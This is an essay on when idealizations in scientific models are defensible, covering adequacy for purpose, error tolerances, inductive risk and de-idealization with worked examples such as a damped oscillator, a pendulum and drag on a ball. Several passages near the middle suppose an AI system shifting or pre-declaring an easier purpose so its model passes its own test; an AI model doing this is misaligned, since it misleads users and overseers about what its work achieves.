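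A geneticist wants to know how long a variant with a 1 percent reproductive advantage will take to rise from 10 percent of all copies to 90 percent in a population of a million. If the population were infinite, the ratio of this variant to the alternative would grow by 1 percent each generation. It has to rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, which takes about 440 generations. In the actual population, drift would typically change that by only about four generations. Assuming an infinite population is therefore a sound minimalist idealization here, because selection makes the difference to the result and drift does not. According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, some philosophers defend such models in general on these grounds.

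Suppose the same variant has just arisen by mutation as a single copy in the same population, and the geneticist asks whether it will spread. In the infinite-population model, it always does. But a real single copy, though it leaves 1.01 copies on average, has about a 36 percent chance of leaving none, and its lineage faces similar risks for many generations. The standard approximation puts its chance of avoiding extinction at about twice its advantage, or 2 percent. The model is therefore wrong about 98 percent of the time, and a larger population would hardly help, because the risk comes from the small number of copies. A modeler can't defend the assumption here by saying that a million is practically infinite, although that defense would work for some other questions.

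The assumption fails more obviously for a herd of 50 breeding animals. On average, the herd loses 1 percent of its genetic variation each generation and about 40 percent over 50 generations, while the infinite-population model predicts no loss, so drift is not negligible. Tractability was a reasonable defense when people did these calculations by hand, but a short program can now simulate 50 animals in seconds. The modeler can fairly call the model an early step only if they go on to run the simulation.

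A geneticist can still keep the infinite population as one model among several. Geneticists commonly use a model of random survival while a new mutation is rare, then switch to the infinite-population equation once it has spread enough for chance to matter little. The models contradict each other about population size, but each has a definite range of use. In the Hawk-Dove game, the infinite population helps to show that selection among individuals could favor restraint, which is all Maynard Smith and Price needed it for. It would not help the manager of the herd, who needs to know how much variation 50 animals will lose.

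## Defensible for what: the purpose, the quantity and the tolerance

In a population of a million, assuming an infinite population gave a good answer about a common gene variant but a very bad one about a new mutation. The assumption was equally false both times, so its falsity can't explain why it failed for the mutation. In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) defends a standard that fits such cases, called *adequacy for purpose*. A model meets this standard if it serves a stated use, whatever else it gets wrong.

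Parker proposes testing whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Testing whether it is true has little point, because modelers already know their models are false in places. Treating a model as confirmed because some of its results fit observations can even do harm, since people may then trust other results that the idealizations have distorted. A model with many false assumptions can still be adequate for a given purpose, but evidence of that may count for little when the purpose changes.

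### What to specify first

An overseer can't judge an idealization against a vague purpose. Winsberg and Harvard (2024), in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, point out that people usually state a model's purpose relative to a standard of accuracy and a range of cases. For a model that produces numbers, the overseer needs to know the purpose, the quantity of interest, the range of conditions, and the *tolerance*, which is the largest error in that quantity that the purpose allows.

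Winsberg and Harvard illustrate this with a very simple climate model. It treats the Earth as a uniform sphere that absorbs sunlight and radiates heat, and it sets the two flows equal:

(1 − α)S/4 = σT⁴.

Here S is the sunlight arriving per square meter, α is the fraction reflected, σ is a physical constant and T is the temperature. If the Earth reflects 30 percent of the sunlight, T is about −18 °C, while the real average is about 15 °C. An error of 33 degrees makes the model useless for predicting the temperature. But it explains well why the Earth has a steady temperature. A warmer planet radiates more heat, so the Earth warms only until the outgoing heat matches the absorbed sunlight.

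Scientists also judge far more detailed climate models differently depending on the quantity being estimated. The conference paper *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists gave some models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but did not do so for some other variables.

The range of conditions covers more than the physical system. On Parker's account, a model has to suit its target, user, method of use and circumstances all at once. An idealization might amplify errors that forecasters commonly make in estimating today's weather, but the same model might forecast well from better starting data. The equations can also be so accurate and complicated that the user can't find the explanation in them.

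Parker also stresses that parts of a model can compensate for each other. Climate models are too coarse to simulate individual clouds, so they use rough formulas instead. Winsberg and Harvard report that modelers sometimes make these formulas wrong on purpose to offset other known errors. Correcting only the cloud formulas could make such a model worse. A reviewer who rejects the least realistic assumptions one by one may therefore damage a model that works.

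### One idealization and two quantities

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI*, make the dependence on purpose exact with a damped oscillator. Picture a weight on a spring, with a strong damper that resists motion. Someone pulls the weight aside and lets go. With suitable units of time and distance, its displacement x obeys

εx″ + x′ + x = 0,

where x′ is the velocity and x″ the acceleration. The weight starts at x = 1 with zero velocity. The number ε equals mk/γ², where m is the mass, k the stiffness of the spring and γ the strength of the damping. For a half-kilogram weight, a spring of 10 newtons per meter and a damper of 10 newton-seconds per meter, ε is 0.05 and one unit of time is one second.

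The first term represents inertia. A modeler might drop it when ε is small, which leaves x′ + x = 0. The solution is x = e^(−τ), where τ is time in the new units, so the weight slides back ever more slowly.

The simplified model works well for displacement. If the initial pull is 10 cm, the largest error at ε = 0.05 is 4 mm, and it occurs about an eighth of a second after release. The weight returns to within 1 cm of its resting place after 2.30 seconds in the simplified model and 2.24 seconds in the full equation. Nee and colleagues set a tolerance of 0.05, or 5 percent of the initial pull, and find that the simplified model stays within it up to an ε of about 0.065.

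The simplified equation gets the velocity wrong from the start. The full equation needs a starting position and a starting velocity, but the simplified one takes only a position. When x starts at 1, x′ = −x gives a starting velocity of −1, although the real weight starts at rest. The maximum velocity error over the full time window is therefore at least 1 for every positive ε. A lighter weight gets close to the predicted velocity sooner, but the error at the moment of release is still 1.

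So a person can drop the inertia to work out when the weight will be back, but not to find the force on the damper at release, which the simplified model puts at 1 newton when it is really zero. The time window also matters. At ε = 0.03, leaving out the first tenth of a time unit cuts the largest velocity error, calculated from the exact solution, from 1 to about 0.047, which is within the tolerance. Someone who starts measuring only after that can drop the inertia even when predicting velocity.

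Nee and colleagues give a second example. Two electrons share two sites, and the energy gap between two arrangements of their spins is approximately 4t²/U, where t measures how easily the electrons hop and U is the extra energy needed to put both on one site. When t is a tenth of U, this formula overstates the gap by 3.9 percent, which is within a 5 percent tolerance. The formula also implies that the gap grows as the second power of t, while the true power at that point is about 1.93. That error of 0.07 exceeds a tolerance of 0.05. Under these tolerances, the formula is accurate enough for calculating the gap in this material but not for predicting how the gap responds to a change in t.

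### The validity record

Nee and colleagues propose recording the claimed scope of a simplification as nine items. The right-hand column shows these items for the weight on the spring, with displacement as the quantity of interest.

| Item | Meaning | Entry for the spring |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | The fuller model that serves as the standard | εx″ + x′ + x = 0, starting at rest from x = 1 |
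| Reduction | The simplified model, the terms it drops and the small number that controls the error | x′ + x = 0, without inertia, controlled by ε |
| Target quantities | What the user wants to know | Displacement |
| Parameter domain | The range of systems covered | ε = 0.05 |
| Observation window | The period over which the error counts | 0 to 8 time units |
| Scales | What to divide each error by | The initial displacement |
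| Tolerances | The largest acceptable errors | 0.05 |
| Error bounds | Upper limits on the errors, with a proof | 0.0945, by a proof valid for ε up to 0.25 |
| Transformations or interventions | Changes that the simplified model must handle correctly | Multiplying mass, damping and stiffness by one factor must not change the verdict |

The actual error is 0.040, so the simplification passes. The proven bound of 0.0945 is above the tolerance, so it would not have guaranteed a pass. The bound adds the sizes of the errors from the missing term and the wrong starting velocity, but here those errors have opposite signs and partly cancel. The bound guarantees a pass only up to an ε of about 0.026. Between 0.026 and 0.065 the simplification is good enough, but a modeler has to show that another way, such as by solving the full equation.

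The record's main limitation is its first item, the reference model. Every error is measured relative to that model, so the record is informative about the target only if the reference model describes the target well. Even a filled-in record can't reveal an error that both models share. Kelvin's flat block, for example, would get an excellent record against a solid sphere, but the age would still be far too low, because the sphere has the same rigid interior.

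Nee and colleagues also built 256 tasks for AI systems from examples like these, posing each of 128 problems in two equivalent ways, but had not yet run them on language models. In some of the oscillator tasks, the simplification passes without a guarantee, and a system has to report both facts. The tasks supply the equations and the simplification, so a good score would show that a system can judge an idealization someone else chose, but it would be weaker evidence that the system chooses well when it builds the model itself.

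### Sullivan's framework

In *SIDEs*, Emily Sullivan (2024) proposes a less mathematical way to tell successful idealizations from deceptive ones. Sullivan designed it for explainable AI, methods that give simple accounts of why a complicated AI model made a decision. One of them, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's behavior near a single case, such as a loan application. Critics object that such explanations are false. Sullivan replies that the ideal gas law is false too, so falsehood alone can't be the problem.

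Sullivan's framework has four phases. The evaluator first considers the purpose of the explanation and whether it suits the setting. The second phase covers the kind of idealization and its justification, using categories borrowed from Weisberg. The third covers ideals and rules, meaning the values behind the idealization practice and the tests that show whether a method satisfies them. In the fourth, the evaluator considers what users see and whether they understand the purpose and limits of the explanation. An idealization succeeds if it meets the standard at every phase and the phases fit together.

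Checking the fit between phases catches some errors that checking accuracy would miss. Suppose a bank's AI model rejects a loan application, and an explanation method generates the advice to pay off some debt. That may be good advice even if debt was not the main reason for the rejection. It becomes deceptive if the applicant concludes that debt was the main reason, since the real one might have been something they can't change, such as their gender.

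Much of this carries over to an AI system's own scientific models. Sullivan's example of a failed scientific idealization is a Dutch nitrogen pollution model from 2021. To save computing time, the modelers cut off the spread of nitrogen from roads at 5 km but let nitrogen from farms travel much farther. They later removed the cutoff because it put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms. Such a cutoff might do little harm in a model of pollution right beside a road. But anyone who knew the results would be used to compare farms with roads could have seen the problem without measuring any nitrogen, because the model treated the two sources differently.

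The last phase probably matters even more for scientific models. Sullivan notes that the ideal gas law works partly because its users generally know enough physics to see where the idealizations are. Someone who asks an AI system to model an unfamiliar subject often doesn't know enough about it to spot the model's idealizations.

The third phase is harder to apply to scientific models. An explanation method idealizes another model, which an evaluator can run as often as they like. One of Sullivan's suggested tests is to remove all the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the AI model still makes the same decision. A reviewer checking a model of the Earth's cooling can't remove the Earth's radioactivity and let it cool again. Reviewers of scientific models can run the test on a fuller model, but that only compares two models and doesn't show whether the fuller one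 is right about the world.

Sullivan recognizes this difference and says the two comparisons need different standards. Advice to a loan applicant, for instance, has to get real causes right, because paying off debt may change other things about the applicant's finances. The framework is therefore a good guide to what a reviewer of scientific models should ask, but it can't supply the answer at the third phase. It also doesn't set a tolerance, though Sullivan suggests that even 80 percent agreement between an explanation and the AI model may be too low for some purposes.

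### Defensible choices and lucky ones

A defensible idealization can still give a wrong result, and an indefensible one can give a right result, so there are four possible combinations.

Suppose a modeler works out that ε is 0.02, checks the bound, and drops the inertia to predict displacement. The choice is justified and the result is right. Another modeler has a spring with an ε of 0.05 and drops the inertia without working out ε, because a textbook did so for a different spring. The error is 0.04, which is within the tolerance, but only by luck. If the second modeler had solved the full equation first and found this error, the same choice would have been defensible. You can't tell from the finished model whether the modeler checked.

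Kelvin supplies both kinds of wrong result. His 1862 estimate was defensible, but his upper limit no longer was after Perry's letters.

Parker makes a related distinction between success in one use of a model and reliability in a type of use. A climate scientist might use a model to determine correctly whether greenhouse gases caused most of the warming since 1950, even though the same model would often give wrong answers about other changes in climate. That model was adequate on one occasion. A storm-surge model that repeatedly lets forecasters predict dangerous water levels correctly is adequate for a type of use. Parker thinks luck is unlikely to explain success across many cases. But reliability is not the same as justification, because a modeler can have good evidence for a method that turns out to be unreliable, as Kelvin did.

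For an overseer of an AI system, reliability usually matters more than a single success, because the system will make the same kind of choice many times. A system that always drops the inertia term when it predicts displacement would pass a test at ε = 0.05. But its predictions would stay within the tolerance for only about a quarter of springs with ε spread evenly between 0 and 0.25. Grading only the result rewards this habit until a case comes up where it fails. An overseer who grades only the justification may reward a careful argument that rests on bad evidence, but when nobody can observe the right answer, there is little else to grade.

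Relying on the deliberately wrong cloud formulas is defensible if the modelers know which errors offset each other and have tested the combination under conditions like those of interest. If they adjusted the formulas until the output matched past data and can't explain why they work, good results may be luck, and the errors may stop offsetting each other in a warmer climate.

### Who should set the tolerance

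The equations show how large an error is, but whether it is acceptable depends on the consequences of a mistake. Philosophers call the general point the argument from *inductive risk*, and Lusk and Elliott (2022) connect it to Parker's standard in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*.

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the more serious a mistake would be, the surer people need to be before they accept a claim. One of his examples was the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective, based on a sample. A modest sample is enough if the buckles are for trousers, but the claim needs much stronger evidence if they are for seat belts. Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that people use the same claim for different purposes. A doctor who wants to vaccinate a child and a vet who wants to vaccinate a monkey may both ask whether a polio vaccine is safe, and no single decision to accept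 or reject the claim suits both of them.

Lusk and Elliott answer Jeffrey by including the purpose in the claim. "Adequate for trousers" and "adequate for seat belts" are different claims, so a person can consistently accept one and reject the other. This seems right, and it applies to idealizations too. "Dropping the inertia is acceptable" is incomplete, like "the buckles are fine," because it doesn't state a purpose.

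The consequences of error affect both the size of the acceptable error and the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Suppose someone measures ε as 0.05 with a standard error of 0.01. If measurement errors are normally distributed, there is about a 7 percent chance that the true value is above 0.065, which would put the displacement error over the tolerance. A toymaker could probably accept that risk, but a manufacturer of medical pumps should measure again or keep the inertia term.

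The user is the obvious person to set both numbers, because the user knows what the result is for. In a study of water policy for the Rhine delta, which Parker, Lusk and Elliott all discuss, the modelers worked with stakeholders to decide what would make the model adequate. They needed a fast model to compare many policies, so they accepted inaccuracies too small to matter to the decision makers.

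However, the user may not be the person harmed by a mistake. Lusk and Elliott discuss Heather Douglas's work on experiments that test whether dioxins cause cancer in animals. An experiment that misses a real danger leads to weak regulation and harms the public, while a false alarm costs industry money. A chemical company that commissions a model of such a risk therefore has a reason to tolerate missed dangers more readily than false alarms. In such cases, someone who answers to both the public and industry, such as a regulator, should set the tolerance.

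Some philosophers would rather keep these judgments out of science by having modelers report the likely error and let each user compare it with their own tolerance. This is good practice when the error can be calculated, and an AI system that reports a displacement error of 0.04 is more useful than one that just calls the model accurate. But Harvard and Winsberg (2022) argue in *The Epistemic Risk in Representation* that values enter earlier, when scientists decide what to represent. They call the danger of choosing badly at this stage *representational risk*. For example, a trial that compares a new drug with one older drug doesn't show how the new drug compares with a different older drug, however carefully the researchers report their uncertainty. Similarly, an AI system that reports only the displacement error has already decided that the user doesn't need the velocity.

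People who ask an AI system for a model rarely state a tolerance, so the system has to ask for one or assume one. If it assumes one, it should tell the user what it is. But this doesn't help much when someone else ends up using the model. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from research on microbes to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor tool for evaluation when different people generate the data and use it. AI-built models could easily have the same problem. A user might pass a model made for a rough comparison to colleagues who never saw the original request, and they might use it in a safety calculation.

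### Changing the purpose afterwards

If a model only has to be good enough for its purpose, a modeler whose model fails can name an easier purpose. Almost any model is adequate for something, if only for illustrating its own assumptions, so a standard that allowed this change of purpose would rule out almost no models.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can establish whether climate models are adequate for predicting long-term changes within stated margins. When this is unclear, Parker suggests that evaluators consider an easier purpose that is also of interest, such as showing which changes are possible. This is reasonable if everyone then treats the results as possibilities. It would be misleading to defend the models as a source of possibilities and then use their numbers as predictions.

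Economists call a model a "chameleon" when people put it to stronger uses than its assumptions support. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) describes how the finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer traces chameleons to "bookshelf models," whose assumptions are unrealistic, but not quite enough for people to dismiss them outright. A bookshelf model is harmless as a theoretical exercise, but it becomes a chameleon when people apply its conclusions to the real economy without checking whether its assumptions hold there.

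The oscillator example shows how easily a modeler can change the purpose without appearing to. If the velocity prediction fails at ε = 0.03, the modeler can get a passing result by starting the time window a tenth of a unit later, dividing the error by a larger number, raising the tolerance, or reporting displacement instead. None of these steps changes the model, and each may have a sensible reason. Musgrave warned about a similar slide between justifications, but here the modeler changes the purpose while the assumption keeps its status.

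The usual remedy is to set the purpose in advance. Nee and colleagues require modelers to declare the rule for scaling errors before the evaluation, and modelers should also declare the quantity, the window and the tolerance by then. An AI system can easily write these down before it runs anything. Purposes sometimes change for good reasons, because people learn from a first model what they need to know. In that case the modeler can state the new purpose and say that the model failed the old one.

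Writing the purpose down first doesn't help if the modeler also chooses it. An AI system that expects to model velocity poorly could declare at the outset that it will model only displacement, and then honestly pass its own test. The overseer has to compare the declared purpose with what the user asked for. If the user wanted to know the force on the damper at release, an accurate displacement curve doesn't provide it.

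## Checking an idealization by removing it

Once the overseer knows the purpose and the tolerance, the most direct way to check an idealization is to relax it and see how much the answer changes. Philosophers call this *de-idealization*. Some also use the word for comparing the model with something more realistic, which may be possible even when nobody can relax the assumption.

### McMullin's test and the Bohr atom

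Ernan McMullin, who named Galilean idealization, held that we can trust an idealization when relaxing it improves the model. If a modeler restores a neglected factor for good theoretical reasons and the predictions move closer to the measurements, McMullin took that as evidence that the simple model already had roughly the right structure. If the structure were wrong, there would be no reason to expect correcting one false assumption to help.

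His main example was Niels Bohr's 1913 model of hydrogen. In it, a single electron circles the nucleus in one of a set of permitted orbits and emits light when it drops to a lower one. The model gave the constant that fixes the frequencies of this light, correct to three figures. But Bohr treated the nucleus as infinitely heavy, so it never moved, and he ignored relativity.

Relaxing each assumption improved the model. If nuclei never move, certain lines in the spectrum of ionized helium should have exactly four times the frequency of the matching hydrogen lines. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler measured a ratio of 4.0016. Bohr then let the nuclei move slightly and calculated a ratio of 4.00163. This movement matters more for hydrogen because its nucleus is lighter.

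Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity to Bohr's model in 1916. The electron in hydrogen's lowest orbit travels at about 1/137 of the speed of light, so the correction is small, but it splits some energy levels into several close ones. This accounted for the *fine structure* of the spectrum, in which an apparently single line is really several. In hydrogen's red line, the splitting is about one part in 40,000 of the frequency. As Luo and Chua point out, Sommerfeld's theory reduces to Bohr's when the electron moves slowly, so it explains why Bohr's model worked so well without relativity.

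Yet electrons don't travel in orbits. Modern quantum theory gives Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen's fine structure, but the derivation relies partly on the electron's spin, which nobody knew about in 1916. Sommerfeld's success was therefore good evidence that Bohr could neglect relativity for most purposes, but much weaker evidence for the rest of the model.

Luo and Chua quote a related principle from the philosopher John Earman, who wrote in 2004 that an effect isn't genuine if it disappears when the modeler removes the idealizations. Unlike McMullin's test, which gives a reason to trust a model, Earman's principle gives a reason to distrust one of its results.

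### A pendulum

A pendulum of length L at an angle θ from the vertical obeys

θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ.

Modelers usually replace sin θ with θ, measured in radians. Under this approximation, a pendulum released at an angle A follows θ = A cos ωt, with ω = √(g/L), and its period is 2π√(L/g) for any A.

The modeler can estimate the error without solving the full equation. Since sin θ = θ − θ³/6 + …, the largest omitted term is θ³/6. At a release angle of 20°, A is 0.349, and the omitted term is never more than 2 percent of the one the modeler kept. To find its effect on the period, put the simple solution into it and use

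cos³ωt = ¾ cos ωt + ¼ cos 3ωt.

The part that oscillates at the same frequency as the swing weakens the restoring force by a fraction A²/8. The period varies inversely with the square root of that force, so it lengthens by a fraction of about A²/16.

For a release at 20°, this gives 0.76 percent, and the exact figure is 0.77 percent. At 90° the estimate is 15 percent and the exact figure 18 percent. The estimate is less accurate there, but it is still large enough to show that the simple formula is unreliable. A clock designed with the simple formula would lose about 11 minutes a day if its pendulum swung 20° to each side, but only about 7 seconds a day if it swung 2°.

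Earman's principle correctly implies that the pendulum's constant period isn't a genuine effect, because the real period always depends on the size of the swing. But the period is nearly constant for small swings, which is enough for building a clock.

This method assumes that a small omitted term has a small effect, which is not always true.

### A ball in a fluid without viscosity

Around 1750 the mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert calculated the drag on a body moving steadily through a fluid with no *viscosity*, or internal friction. He got zero, but water does exert drag on a body moving through it.

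Consider a smooth ball 10 cm across in a wind of 10 meters per second. In the frictionless model, the pressure on its surface at an angle φ from the front is

p = p₀ + ½ρU²(1 − (9/4) sin²φ),

where p₀ is the pressure far away, ρ the density of air and U the wind speed. The pressure is highest at the front and lowest around the middle. But sin²φ is the same at φ and at 180° − φ, so the pressure on the back matches the pressure on the front, and the two pushes cancel. The drag on a real ball would be about 0.22 newtons.

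Viscosity looks far too weak to explain the difference. The usual measure of its importance is the Reynolds number, which compares the effect of the fluid's momentum with that of its viscosity and is about 67,000 here. The method that worked for the pendulum makes the idealization look perfect, because the omitted viscous term is exactly zero everywhere in the air when calculated from the frictionless flow.

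The frictionless model fails at the ball's surface, where real air sticks but frictionless air would slide past at up to one and a half times the wind speed. Viscosity brings the air's speed down to zero within a layer about a millimeter thick, where it matters as much as momentum does. Ludwig Prandtl explained the consequences in 1904. The slowed air has too little momentum to follow the surface around the back of the ball, where the pressure rises, so it breaks away. This leaves a broad wake whose pressure is too low to balance the push on the front. Friction along the surface directly contributes only a few percent of the drag.

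Making a fluid less viscous doesn't bring the drag on a ball closer to d'Alembert's value of zero. If you divide the drag by ½ρU² and by the ball's cross-section, the result stays at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 for Reynolds numbers from about 1,000 to 200,000. It drops at higher Reynolds numbers but never approaches zero. Drag in a nearly frictionless fluid therefore differs from drag in a frictionless one, much as the surface-to-volume ratio of Norton's long ellipsoids differs from that of the infinite cylinder. This happens because dropping viscosity also drops the condition that air sticks to the ball's surface, just as dropping inertia from the damped oscillator also dropped the condition on its starting velocity.

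Earman's principle correctly rules out the frictionless model's prediction of zero drag. The model still predicts the pressure near the front of the ball well, so a modeler can defend using it for that purpose.

### Modelers who start simple

D'Alembert couldn't have relaxed his assumption that the fluid had no viscosity. Nobody wrote down general equations of motion for a viscous fluid until the 1820s, so he hadn't removed viscosity from a fuller theory and had no viscous terms to restore. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, argue that this is common because scientists often begin with something simple and abstract rather than cutting down a full description. In such cases, de-idealization can't be the reversal of the modeler's steps that some philosophers picture, because the modeler never removed anything.

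One of their examples is the "economic man" that the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, who has perfect knowledge and foresight. Knight distinguished risks, which have known probabilities, from genuine uncertainty, which has none. He also came to think that his economic man was really a slot machine, with no intelligence or power to reason. Relaxing the assumption of perfect knowledge would therefore mean giving the man a mind, which is much harder than adding some ignorance by adjusting a number.

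Knuuttila and Morgan describe four activities that de-idealizing can involve. Health economists need all four to turn the abstract idea of utility into "quality-adjusted life years." They *concretize* the idea by deciding what utility means for a patient. They *reformulate* it mathematically, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. They *recompose* the model by adding influences such as age and family circumstances, which may affect one another. They *situate* it by fitting it to a particular treatment and health system. These activities introduce new simplifications, such as the assumption that equal steps on the scale are equally valuable, without undoing any earlier ones.

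This objection applies more to the word "reversal" than to the check. Prandtl didn't have to retrace d'Alembert's steps to show what was wrong with the result. But a relaxed model does contain new assumptions, and a change in the answer may come from one of them. Knuuttila and Morgan also warn that factors small enough to neglect separately may matter together. If ten omitted factors would each lower the answer by 1 percent, together they would lower it by nearly 10 percent.

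### Idealizations that nobody wants to remove

Some philosophers doubt that scientists need to remove idealizations. In *Idealization and the Limits of Science*, Potochnik (2014) calls idealizations "rampant and unchecked," meaning that scientists use them everywhere and make little effort to eliminate them or control their influence. Potochnik doesn't consider this a fault, arguing that science ultimately aims at understanding and that idealizations help people see simple patterns in a complicated world. *The Diverse Aims of Science* points out that scientists still use the ideal gas law although they have a more accurate equation, because for many purposes the extra accuracy would be a hindrance.

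Currie, in *Big Dragons on Small Islands*, a review of Potochnik's 2017 book, discusses a study that related the size of a region's largest animals to its land area, the animals' diet and whether they are warm-blooded. The researchers estimated that the Indonesian island of Flores could support a warm-blooded top carnivore of only about 5 kg. The Komodo dragon can reach 70 kg because it is cold-blooded and needs less food. The researchers named several other factors that might upset their predictions but left them out because they wanted a broad pattern against which exceptions would stand out. Currie wonders whether such a model misdescribes anything or merely omits things. If much of what Potochnik calls idealization is only omission, then idealization in the strict sense may be less rampant than Potochnik claims.

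In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik proposes that an idealization is acceptable only if its departure from the truth is insignificant, given its role in the model and the model's purpose. A biologist studying natural selection may assume an infinite population even if genetic drift affected the outcome, as long as drift didn't swamp selection. This standard is sensible, but it seems to require a check, because someone needs an estimate of the drift to find out whether it swamped selection. Luo and Chua add that a scientist who has made such a check can go on using the simpler model.

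### Distortions that work together

Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, criticizes philosophers who divide a model into accurate parts that account for its success and inaccurate parts that distort only what is irrelevant. If a model can't be divided this way, relaxing one assumption at a time may reveal little.

Rice's earlier paper, *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, discusses a model of eiders, ducks that dive for mussels around Arctic sea ice. Eiders often dive most when the tidal currents are strong, although diving gains them the least energy then. Biologists divided the 372-minute tidal cycle into one-minute steps. At each step, a simulated duck could dive, rest on the water or climb onto the ice, and the biologists calculated which sequence of choices gained the most energy. The version that included digestion matched the real ducks best. To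 explain such behavior by evolution, however, modelers typically assume an infinite population, offspring identical to their parents, and selection pressures that never change. Rice argues that these assumptions together distort natural selection, the cause that the explanation relies on. They also allow biologists to use the mathematics, so removing one may leave them with no calculation rather than a slightly better one.

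The assumptions in the eider model seem easier to separate than Rice suggests. The biologists learned that digestion mattered by comparing versions with and without it, and the infinite population is used in the evolutionary argument, not in the energy calculation. But Rice is right that the effect of one assumption can depend on the others. Leaving out radioactivity does little harm in Kelvin's model of a rigid Earth, so someone who tested the omission only there would call it harmless. It matters much more if the interior circulates and brings up heat from the whole mantle.

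### Infinite limits

A strict reading of Earman's principle would wrongly imply that boiling isn't genuine. At its boiling point, water suddenly turns to vapor and its density drops sharply. *Statistical mechanics*, the theory that derives the behavior of bulk matter from its molecules, gives a perfectly sudden change only for infinitely many molecules, and a kettle contains a finite number. For a finite number, the theory adds up terms of the form e^(−E/kT), where E is an energy, k a constant and T the temperature. Each term changes smoothly with temperature, so their sum does too. The philosopher Robert Batterman concludes that the infinite limit is essential for explaining such transitions.

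In *Less is Different*, Butterfield (2011) accepts that deducing a perfectly sudden change requires the infinite limit. But he argues that a weaker form of the same behavior already occurs in finite systems, and that only the weaker form is physically real. A toy calculation shows how close the weaker form can come to a perfectly sudden change. Suppose that N water molecules are either all liquid or all vapor. At ΔT degrees above the boiling point, the odds in favor of vapor are about e^(13NΔT/T), because evaporating one molecule takes about 13 times the energy kT. For 100 molecules, the chance of vapor rises from 10 to 90 percent over a little more than 1 °C. For a gram of water, the same rise happens over about 4 × 10⁻²¹ °C, which no thermometer could distinguish from a jump.

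Norton argues that physicists can take the limit of the properties of larger and larger finite systems without supposing that an infinite system exists. This matters because infinite systems can behave absurdly. For instance, an infinite row of masses joined by springs can start moving spontaneously, violating conservation of energy, although no finite row can. On Norton's account, the standard analysis of phase transitions uses the limit only to approximate finite systems.

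Butterfield and Norton seem to be right, and their replies suggest an amendment to Earman's principle. Perfectly sudden boiling and zero drag both disappear as soon as the modeler leaves the idealized case. But the boiling changes by an undetectable amount, while the drag on the ball rises from zero to 0.22 newtons. An overseer should therefore ask how much the result changes when the model uses the real number of molecules or the real viscosity.

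### Luo and Chua's three weaker procedures

Luo and Chua (February 2026) accept much of the criticism but think it applies only to *full* de-idealization, a return to a complete description of the target. Nobody has a complete description of anything, so no model could pass that test. They ask only that a model be close, in the respects that matter for its purpose, to something we have reason to think is more realistic, even if that too contains idealizations.

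Their first procedure stays *within a family of models* and varies a parameter. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, is the special case of van der Waals's equation

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

in which a and b are zero. The constant a represents the attraction between molecules, and b represents the space they take up. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 25 °C in a 24.5-liter container, the two equations differ by about 0.4 percent. In half a liter, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of about 50 bar and van der Waals's equation about 40. The pendulum belongs here too, with the angle of release as the parameter. This procedure gives the size of the error, but it needs a suitable parameter and a smooth approach to the idealized case. Luo and Chua acknowledge that modelers don't always have both, and d'Alembert's fluid lacks the second.

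The next procedure is to look for the same feature in a different kind of model. The earliest models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and contained singularities, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. Physicists long suspected that the symmetry was responsible, but they had no simple way to relax it. Starting in 1965, Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking proved by other mathematical methods that singularities occur without perfect symmetry, under some general conditions. One condition is a *trapped surface*, from which even outgoing light converges. It was unclear whether such surfaces could form in reality until 2009, when Demetrios Christodoulou showed that they can, without special starting conditions.

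The link between these models is looser than an error estimate would provide. In the later theorems, a singularity is a place where a path through spacetime ends, which doesn't always involve infinite curvature. Luo and Chua think the two ideas of a singularity are close enough. Luo and Chua also allow comparisons between models of different things. For example, physicists can describe the energy of gravitational waves precisely only by assuming that spacetime is flat at infinity. But at large but finite distances, gravitational waves behave similarly to electromagnetic waves, which certainly carry energy. This similarity supports the conclusion that gravitational waves carry energy too, though only to the extent that the analogy is good.

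The remaining procedure uses *measurement*. The long axis of the Moon's orbit turns by about 3° a month, but early calculations from Newton's law of gravity gave only half that. The French mathematician Alexis Clairaut at first proposed changing the law. He then carried the approximation one step further and found the missing half, so the law did not need changing. Luo and Chua look for a series of refinements that bring the predictions closer to many different measurements. The error left at each stage indicates where people can safely use the model, and its pattern may help show what is missing. Bohr's model eventually failed this test because some discrepancies remained after every refinement.

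A close match at one moment is much weaker evidence than agreement that improves over the years. In 1964 physicists used the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down, to calculate a number that describes how a fluid behaves near its critical point. They got 5.2, while older theories gave 3 and measurements suggested about 4.2. The Ising result was only slightly closer, but the model's agreement with measurements improved in later years. This procedure needs measurements of the target.

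### Asking an AI system to relax one assumption

Suppose an overseer asks an AI system for the drag on the 10 cm ball. The system uses the frictionless model and returns zero. The overseer tells it to restore viscosity and report the change. The system might keep the frictionless flow and calculate how much energy viscosity would dissipate in it. This gives a drag of 12πμaU, where μ is the viscosity of air and a is now the ball's radius. The result is 0.0003 newtons, so the system reports that viscosity makes almost no difference.

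That figure is about 650 times too small. The formula works well for a clean bubble rising through water, because water slides along the bubble's surface, but air sticks to a solid ball. McMullin's test would expose the mistake if someone had measured the drag, since the supposedly better model would still be badly wrong. Without a measurement, the overseer has to ask whether the system relaxed the assumption by solving the problem again or only by adding a correction to the old solution.

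"Restore viscosity" could mean several different things, so the system should list what it put in place of the old assumption. Knuuttila and Morgan's argument is a reason to ask for this list every time. Even a full simulation with viscosity in its equations can't represent a layer of air 1 mm thick if it divides the air into cells 5 mm wide.

If Rice is right, testing assumptions one at a time isn't enough. An AI system can also relax them in pairs. Ten assumptions make 45 pairs, which is manageable for a model that runs quickly. If the system can't relax an assumption without losing the whole calculation, it should say so, because being unable to run the test is different from finding that the result doesn't change.

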